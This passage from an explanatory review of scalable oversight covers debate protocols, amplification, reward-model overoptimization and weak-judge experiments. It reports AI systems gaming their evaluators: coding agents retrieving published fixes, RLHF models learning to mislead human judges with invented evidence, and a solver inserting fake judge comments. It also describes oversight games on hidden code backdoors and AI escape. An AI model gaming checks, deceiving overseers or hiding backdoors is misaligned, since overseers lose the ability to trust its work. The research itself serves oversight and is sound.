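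In the mathematical version, the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Working alone, it can answer the questions in P. If one AI can give it a certificate to check, it can answer those in NP. If a second AI can reply, the judge can also settle claims that no counterexample exists. Suppose Alice claims that no subset of 40 given numbers adds up to one million. Bob wins by producing one, and if he is powerful enough to find any subset that exists, his failure shows that Alice is right. With more rounds, the judge can settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play by both AIs settles everything in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include questions about optimal play in Go with a limited number of turns.

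Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers as an illustration. In a small version, the judge wants to know how many primes there are below 64. The answer is 18, but Alice claims 19. She must divide her count between the lower and upper halves of the range. Bob then picks the half where he thinks she is lying, and she has to divide that half in turn.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | Half that Bob disputes |
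|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 | 8 | upper |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 | upper |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | lower |
| 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | lower |
| 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | upper |
| 50–51 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | upper |

Since Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her two halves must be wrong in every round. After six rounds she has to defend the claim that 51 is prime, and she loses because 51 is 3 × 17. The judge has done six additions and checked one number. A hundred rounds would be enough for the roughly 10³⁰ numbers below 2¹⁰⁰. If Alice had given the right total and divided it correctly, Bob would have had no false half to dispute.

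A judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any question an efficient debate can settle, the number of transcript bits the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the example, Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he has to be able to count primes. The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which guarantees that he can.

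### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption for the honest debater. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the reasoning is.

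One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method, and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree with her. Bob disputes this, so raters examine that one study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

A constant number of human judgements can still be large. In this version of the protocol, the number depends on how far small changes in those judgements can shift the final conclusion. With the protocol's figures, even a favourable case requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Such proofs usually aim to show how the amount of work grows, and a practical version would have to require far fewer judgements.

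Doubly-efficient debate also requires a complete written argument that careful people could check, given enough time. The theorem doesn't apply if an AI reaches a good conclusion through reasoning it can't write out as such an argument.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the debate about primes, Alice did not have to give a complete argument, only the parts that Bob disputed. This saves a great deal of writing but creates an opportunity for a dishonest debater, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. The problem arose in debates between people as well as in theory.

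Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which one he would have to find a factor, and no known method for ordinary computers could do that in a reasonable time. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either. Bob loses even though he is right, because Alice has replaced the easy question of whether x is prime with the hard question of where its factors are.

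*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error.

If one of ten parts is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each part a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, where his estimate is off by only a tenth. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about a hundredth, so a flaw that she can't find herself doesn't help her. By the theorem, Bob can on average match any dishonest Alice using computation comparable to hers. But the bound on his computation contains a factor that grows very fast with the number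 of parts and is already about a billion for ten parts.

The drawback is that an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose she claims that most of 99 published papers support a drug. A few mistakes won't matter if 66 of them do, but if only 50 do, a single mistake reverses the conclusion, and Bob can defeat her even if she is right.

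*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a simpler protocol. Bob may either object that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or pick one of its parts to dispute. If Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the drug but most of the 99 don't, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 26 per cent chance of finding an error, and if he picks ten, the chance of finding none is at most about 4 per cent. Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, rather than on average over many questions.

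The debate saves more work when the argument has more levels. If each claim splits into 99 parts at each of three levels, a full check would cover 970,299 claims at the bottom. If every level is as stable as the example with 66 papers, about 64 runs of the debate give a good chance of catching a lie, and a modest multiple of that makes it nearly certain. But if all 99 parts have to be true for the conclusion to hold, as in a proof with no redundant steps, the method saves no work. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

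Stable arguments can make the second debater unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that debate assumes two equally able AIs, one of which tells the truth, and that this may not be realistic. They show that a judge can instead question a single untrusted AI, if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of wrong answers. For one of their protocols, the number of spot checks is inversely proportional to that share, so a conclusion that tolerates 1 per cent of answers being wrong needs about five times as many checks as one that tolerates 5 per cent. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, weak judges do better when the AIs work together to resolve or narrow their disagreement instead of competing.

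The main theorem of prover-estimator debate, which is about how to catch false arguments, was originally false because of the way it defined stability. The theorem was in circulation before three researchers, who later became co-authors, found and corrected the error. Once they had found it, other people could confirm it, as Christiano would expect.

### Amplification

Debate sets a second AI against the first. Amplification uses AI to build a stronger evaluator. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method, in which a person who can't answer a question breaks it into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model and combines their answers. The developers then train the model to answer as this team would, and repeat the process with the new model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*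 (2020) describes a version in which the team also oversees the model as it changes.

This directly answers Armstrong's worry about a search that outgrows its evaluator. The evaluator consists of a person and many copies of the model, so it should be more capable than any single copy, and it improves whenever the model does. If each question splits into ten, one round of training teaches a single model to do the work of ten helpers. After three rounds, if training works perfectly, the model answers as if a thousand of the original helpers had worked on the question.

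Errors can accumulate in the same way. If each of the thousand helpers is right 99 per cent of the time and the answer needs all of them to be right, it will be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. The copies may also share a blind spot, and then adding more of them doesn't help. The person also has to know what to ask. Irving and colleagues point out that debate has an advantage here, because an opponent who wants to win can look for the awkward question the person wouldn't have thought of.

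To save money, a developer may prefer the reverse arrangement, with a small filter in front of a large model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball and others, shows that under standard cryptographic assumptions, a filter that uses less computation than the model it guards can't be relied on to stop all harmful prompts and outputs.

### What the judge has to get right

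The theorems about debate assume that the question has a definite answer, which follows from many small judgements by agreed rules. The question of how many primes are below 64 fits these assumptions, but the question of whether a future society would be good may not, because people might accept every small step in an argument and still disagree about whether they were the right steps. Irving and colleagues raise a similar concern about informal reasoning that nobody can reduce to rules.

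The theorems also assume that the judge answers the small questions correctly. The 2023 version allows judges to disagree, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when judges are wrong about some questions. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a majority vote removes the resulting errors only if the judges don't share them. Experiments are needed to measure how well human and model judges do in practice.

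Even if these errors are rare, they can decide a debate, because the debaters influence which small question the judge has to answer. In the example, Alice could have put her extra prime anywhere, but she chose 51, which looks prime to many people. If the judge believes that 51 is prime and makes no other mistake, a random check of one number below 64 would go wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. But if Alice knows about this mistake, she can put the false prime at 51 in every debate. Bob has to dispute whichever half is false, so he will lead the judge to 51 each time.

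## Experiments that increase the search against a fixed evaluator

It is much harder to see when a reward model has overrated an answer to an everyday question than when a debate about primes has gone wrong, because anyone can check that 51 isn't prime. The true value of an everyday answer is what careful people would think of it, and asking enough of them is expensive. Researchers therefore use a second model, called the gold scorer, in place of the people and treat its scores as true values. A weaker model, the proxy, learns from a limited number of the gold scorer's judgements and then guides the search. The experimenters keep the proxy fixed, increase the search pressure step by step, and record how the gold score changes.

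### Where the gold score peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard version of this design. The gold scorer was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold scorer compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons. A language model then answered ordinary written instructions, and the proxy either picked the best of up to 60,000 answers or supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

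One of the instructions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten candidates, and the gold scorer rated that answer 0.48. When the proxy chose from a hundred candidates, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Scores on individual questions vary erratically, but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves. As the number of candidates increases, the average gold score rises at first and then falls, while the average proxy score keeps rising.

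Two formulas fit the gold curves. In both, R is the average gain in gold score over the original model, and the distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that model.

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the gain from searching, and β describes how quickly that gain turns into a loss. Both depend on the proxy and the search method.

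For best-of-n, the gold score follows a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If the peak comes at 1,000 candidates, the divergence there is 5.9. The gains disappear only when the divergence, which is d², is four times as large. That takes about 50 billion candidates, so a developer who slightly overshoots the peak gives up little of the gain. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Training can move the model much further from the original than best-of-n can, because each step starts from where the previous one ended.

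Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 candidates, and the formula then predicted the results for 60,000. They point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the curves, because with such errors the gold score would never fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

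### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy, β is smaller, so the gold score peaks later and higher. More data has a similar effect, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't help.

In this experiment, using a larger model to write the answers didn't make the search exploit the proxy any faster. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from the search. But its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The experiment compared only two sizes, however, and neither model could study the proxy's weaknesses.

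Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of replacing the proxy during training. If developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new proxy for each, this should add βd log k to the gold score, according to the formula for reinforcement learning. A run with one proxy has gained βd at the distance where its gold score peaks, so using three proxies over that distance would slightly more than double the gain. This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, which nobody had tested.

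### Newer measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall even in *direct alignment* methods, which train a model on people's preferences without building a separate reward model to serve as a proxy. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Instead of a gold score, the paper measured how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the trained model's answers.

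Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the height of the peak depends on the amount of data. They used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. They also proved that, in a simplified model with normally distributed gold scores, the average gain can't exceed

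σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K is the divergence the search may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit, so once K is larger than the other term, more search can't raise it. For best-of-n, the useful number of candidates therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

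More data raises the ceiling very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, a 37 per cent increase for 500 times the data. The measured peaks did grow roughly with the square root of log M. This pattern accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the comparisons were free of noise, and about 95 to 96 per cent when noise had changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, the data couldn't distinguish this pattern from growth with log M itself. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find the best n for each proxy. A developer who has only the proxy can't do that, and the proxy's score doesn't show when the peak has passed.

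A proxy that agrees more often with the gold scorer doesn't necessarily train a better model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other models as judges that compared two stories at a time. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. On a fixed set of stories by people, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold scorer more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the model trained with the judge that answered immediately got the higher score from the gold scorer.

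In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating reached 803 and then fell to 501 as training continued. After the same number of steps, a writer trained with the off-the-shelf version of that judge was rated 542. Yet on a fixed test, training had raised the first judge's agreement with the gold scorer from 60 to 83 per cent. A likely reason for the mismatch is that nobody had selected the test stories for high scores from the judge, whereas a writer in training produces more and more of whatever its judge overrates.

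With a writer of 4 billion parameters, larger immediate judges kept improving the results even past that size, so there is no sign that an evaluator becomes good enough once it matches the search.

### Errors in the gold scorer

The gold scorer also makes mistakes, and these experiments can't detect them. When Gao and colleagues' proxy chose from 30,000 answers to the riddle, it picked a definition of a pothole. The gold scorer rated this answer 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would prefer the sponge, but the experiment counts the pothole as an improvement. If the gold scorer and the proxy share a weakness, a search that exploits it will look successful.

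The result about reasoning judges may have this problem. Its gold scorer was trained on votes on Reddit stories and matched 79 per cent of the votes on stories it hadn't seen, all of which were written by people. The scorer also outputs its verdict immediately, and it was trained by the same method as the judges that did better. Those judges may have done better partly because they make the same mistakes as the scorer. A small follow-up with a different model as the gold scorer was inconclusive.

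The searches are also far weaker than those Armstrong had in mind. Picking the best of 60,000 answers amounts to about 16 yes-or-no choices. Gao and colleagues say their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that their curves may not hold for models that are. The curves describe only searches that come across the proxy's errors by chance or drift towards them.

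### Repeated attempts against imperfect tests

For small programs, a longer list of tests can replace the gold model. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let language models write programs until one passed the standard tests. They then ran a much more thorough set of tests to identify false passes, which are wrong programs that pass the standard tests.

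Suppose that a single attempt is right with probability p, and that a fraction f of wrong programs pass the evaluator. The share of passing programs that are right is then p/(p + (1 − p)f). More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change this share. With p = 20 per cent and f = 10 per cent, the share is 71 per cent after any number of attempts, so the model can never match one that is right 80 per cent of the time on its first attempt. With a proof checker, f is zero, and repeated attempts can eventually solve every task that the model has any chance of solving.

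When tasks differ in difficulty, extra attempts can do harm. The table assumes 10,000 tasks and a false-pass rate of 10 per cent. A single attempt is right 50 per cent of the time on half of the tasks and 1 per cent of the time on the others.

| Attempts allowed per task | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,550 | 745 | 1,805 |
| 3 | 4,265 | 1,742 | 2,523 |
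| 10 | 4,858 | 3,564 | 1,294 |
| 100 | 5,004 | 4,996 | 8 |

The first few attempts solve most of the easy tasks. The remaining tasks are mostly hard, and a program that passes on a hard task is nearly always wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, three attempts are best. If it does four times as much harm, even one attempt does more harm than good on average.

The real results were similar. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computation was free, and that for some models and costs it was zero. Weaker models also had more false passes, and many couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, even with unlimited attempts. This weakens the case for using more search to make up for a poor generator, at least when the tests are this limited. People wrote these tests,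 and tests written by a model might let more mistakes through or reject correct programs.

### Rewards for coding agents

Training a model against tests can teach it about them, which repeated sampling never does. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team at Alibaba (2026) tried four ways of rewarding coding agents, AI systems that edit and run software by themselves. The first was to run tests after an agent had tried to fix a bug in a public software project. Some agents took shortcuts, such as finding the published fix. In one set of training runs, about 4 per cent of attempts retrieved the published fix, and 72 per cent of those passed, compared with 60 per cent of all attempts.

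The developers added a monitor that checks the record of each attempt and reduces the reward for shortcuts. An AI reviewer regularly looks for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents passed with a shortcut fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent, and the share they passed without one rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent. The total pass rate therefore fell from 68.8 to 61.1 per cent, so someone who looked only at the tests would have chosen the agent trained without the monitor.

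Training without the monitor also produced something like the gold and proxy curves. The pass rate could stay high while the share of tasks passed without shortcuts dropped sharply late in training. But the monitor used in training also decided which passes counted as free of shortcuts. Any shortcut it missed was counted as a legitimate pass, so the improvement from training with it may be smaller than it looks.

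The second reward was for web pages. Judges that saw only source code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the agents learned to write more and more of it. The developers replaced these judges with one that clicks through the page in a browser. Code length then stayed stable, and the agents' test scores were higher. When the developers fine-tuned a model on pages that this judge had picked as the best of four, the model's score from human evaluators rose from 78 to 84.

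The developers based the third reward on software engineers' replies to a coding assistant in 125,528 recorded sessions. Another model labelled the replies. Excluding the opening requests, it classed 20 per cent as negative and only 3.5 per cent as positive, because satisfied users usually moved on to the next request. Training the agent to avoid what users had rejected raised its score on an internal benchmark from 14.8 to 28.1 per cent. Of the four rewards, this one comes closest to measuring what users want, although it still depends on a model to interpret their replies.

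The fourth evaluator was an agent that inspected whole software projects and wrote its own tests. As the developers improved its instructions, the rate at which it picked the best of up to four versions rose from 58 to 67 per cent, but it fell to 60 per cent with the most detailed instructions. In some cases the agent repaired the code before scoring it. Fine-tuning on projects the evaluator rated highly gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of projects chosen at random. Fine-tuning on all the projects, about twice as many, gave 24.8, so using more projects without selection worked at least as well as selecting the highly rated ones.

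*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as agents improve, so developers must keep improving the evaluator along with the agent. The results with the monitor and the web pages support this for rewards that only approximate what users want. The other two experiments don't really test it, since neither increases the search until a fixed evaluator fails. The conclusion would be false for a sound proof checker, which doesn't need to improve when the prover does.

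### A superhuman Go program and its blind spot

Go avoids the problem of the gold scorer, because the rules determine who has won. Two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and can capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person, evaluates positions by combining a neural network's estimate of who will win with a search through possible continuations. Its opponent can therefore search for positions that it misjudges.

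In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat the Go program KataGo. The first opponent won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

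They trained a second opponent against the repaired program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. The second opponent loses to amateurs, but it won over 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, where KataGo examines 4,096 continuations per move.

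Humans can exploit this weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from records of the games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from such positions. By May 2023, the ring-building opponent won none of its 50 games against the new version at a low search setting. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it used a variation of the same trick to win 47 per cent of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move. When KataGo examined 100,000, the opponent still won 7 games out of 40. These wins took more computation than the earlier ones, so enough training of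 this kind might eventually make such attacks impractical. The tests don't show how well today's Go programs would resist them.

By most measures, the opponent was weaker than the evaluator it defeated. Its training took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and it was much weaker at Go in general. In one test, it examined 600 continuations per move while KataGo examined ten million. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games, down from 97 per cent when KataGo searched less. An evaluator can therefore be stronger overall and still have an exploitable error.

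The opponent's advantage was knowledge of KataGo itself. It could query KataGo's network for its move in any position and practise against a version that never changed. Similarly, a developer who trains an AI against a fixed reward model gives the AI a very large number of attempts at an evaluator that isn't updated to correct its mistakes.

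## Experiments with judges weaker than the systems they judge

In Go, a weak player beat a far stronger program because it had learned the program's blind spot. People who oversee advanced AI may need a similar advantage, since they will have to judge work by systems that know more or reason better than they do. To study how well weaker judges can do this, experimenters ask questions whose answers they know, choose judges who lack the information or skill to answer alone, and count how often the judges are right with various kinds of AI help. They have tried debate most often, which in theory favours the truth if a lie is harder to tell than to refute.

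### Judges who can't see the evidence

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, handicapped their judges by asking them two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that they couldn't read. In a debate, two copies of a language model with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a tool showed the judge which quotations were genuine. In another condition, called consultancy, a single AI adviser argued for one answer while the judge questioned it. The experimenters assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

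| Judges | Unaided | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Earlier readers who had the text scored 89 per cent on hard questions of this kind, though Khan and colleagues would expect a higher score on the questions they selected.

The experiment also varied the strength of the search. The AIs wrote several arguments at each turn, and another model picked the most persuasive. With a single adviser, stronger selection made model judges less accurate, as Armstrong would expect, because advisers with the wrong answer gained more from it. In debates, more persuasive AIs made the judges more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more. So a stronger search does not necessarily make a fixed evaluator less accurate if an equally strong search works against it.

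Hiding a story from the judge is an unusual handicap, however, because one genuine quotation can supply what the judge lacks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks. In six of them, on subjects such as maths, science and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Most of the judges were weaker models than the debaters. Debate beat a single adviser on all nine tasks, but an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat, so a judge answering alone is a better comparison. On the three tasks with a hidden text, debate beat a judge without the text but not a judge who had it. On the other six, it helped a little or not at all.

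Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend. Judges then believed a single adviser equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, so training on their approval would reinforce its mistakes along with its right answers. When an opponent argued back, judges were slightly less accurate if the AI had chosen the right answer, but much more accurate if it had chosen the wrong one.

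Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest a reason for such mixed results. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model that could see the whole problem then judged the solution. The judge's score averaged how well it recognised right and wrong solutions. Giving the judge the critic's response as well as the proposer's raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models, though in one of these pairs the gain was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

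In some of the successful pairs, the judge was much weaker than the model it judged. One judge could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself, while the model it judged solved 62.5 per cent. Success seemed to depend on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can then work through it. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

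### Trials with human judges

Most of these judges were models, which are cheaper than people but may make different mistakes. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early trial in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant about difficult questions. The participants did better than both the assistant alone and people working unaided.

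Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well overall just by answering when they knew the answer and copying the assistant when they didn't. This strategy works only as long as people know things the AI doesn't.

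Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's answer was right for exactly three of the four, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. They scored about 55 per cent before talking to it and 71 per cent afterwards, but would have scored 75 per cent by copying its answer every time. Reading AI-written arguments for both answers beforehand made people better at catching the AI's mistakes, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. In a second experiment, people checked AI answers by searching the internet and became more confident in the answers, even wrong ones.

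Debate has given better results with people who already hold a view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 points after a debate and fell by 1.3 points after a conversation with a single adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran trials with 507 people. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Participants chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent with a single adviser.

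About 9 of the 16 points gained could come from judges simply becoming unsure, because a group that starts at 41 per cent would score about 50 by tossing coins. The final score, 53 right answers from 92 people, isn't clearly better than guessing. But a separate group of 127 people scored 63 per cent after reading debates, which guessing would rarely produce. Discussing the debates with one another afterwards didn't improve their score. The best result, 65 per cent, came from combining the separate verdicts of several judges and giving more weight to the confident ones.

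The same debates were much less reliable with model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, but Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. A developer who replaces human judges with small models can't assume that the human results apply.

### Training on the judge's approval

Unlike a model trained on human approval, the AI in these trials did not learn from the judges' verdicts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such training in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

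The training used automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, these were two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on public votes about chatbot answers. Programs were rewarded for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests themselves. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They could read the passage or run the program, but they had only three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs.

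| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, public votes about chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at either task, yet people approved of their work more often. In question answering, people misjudged 58.5 per cent of all answers after training, a higher error rate than random guessing would give. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and to write tangled programs that passed the few tests people tried. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on the right answers, their mistakes were far less convincing, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible.

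The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the judges had little time. More time might have exposed many of the errors, though a more capable model might also have made them harder to find. A tool that detects bad code from the internal activity of the model that wrote it was little better than chance on these models, though it worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

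Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a similar effect with an AI judge, and a partial remedy. They trained a model to solve competition-style maths problems and rewarded it when a smaller model accepted its solution. The solver began to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. By 30 per cent through training, about nine in ten solutions contained such comments. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

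In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge could then tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the right answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The result gives some support to Rohin Shah's view, which he argued against Turner, that a grader only has to be robust enough for the agent it grades. Shah took part in this experiment.

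The support is limited, because the critic exploited the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long arguments, which the judge favoured. When the experimenters weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. A rebuttal from the solver partly made up for the weaker judge, but Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The gap in ability was also modest, since the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and was slightly better than the solver when training began. The debate runs needed a learning rate four times lower, so slower training may account for some of the delay in exploitation.

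### Oversight as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight deteriorates as the AI pulls ahead. They used Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results. If the overseer has a rating of G in some game and the AI it oversees has a rating of H, the overseer should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

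The study measured general ability by models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Models of different strengths then played four games against one another, and lines fitted to the results show how skill in each role changes with general ability. The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the AI is 400 points ahead of its overseer in these ratings.

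| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two AIs have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one impostor in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the safest, with a success rate of 51.7 per cent, but a judge who picked a side at random would succeed half the time, so this is almost no oversight. The success rates generally fall further as the gap between the judge and the system grows.

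These figures already assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Short steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when both sides are equally able, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Suppose also that the AI at the end of the chain is 800 points above the first overseer.

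| Steps in the chain | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here, but the chain still fails two times out of three. Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best if the AI has the advantage when both sides are equally able.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a model that got through one step with hidden aims could let the next model through. The skills measured may also not be the ones that matter. In Backdoor Code, for instance, stronger models did better because more of their hidden faults worked, and the working faults were no harder for the overseer to spot. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect which answers people like. The percentages are best read as results for these games and models, and are weak evidence of how large a gap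 people could manage.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

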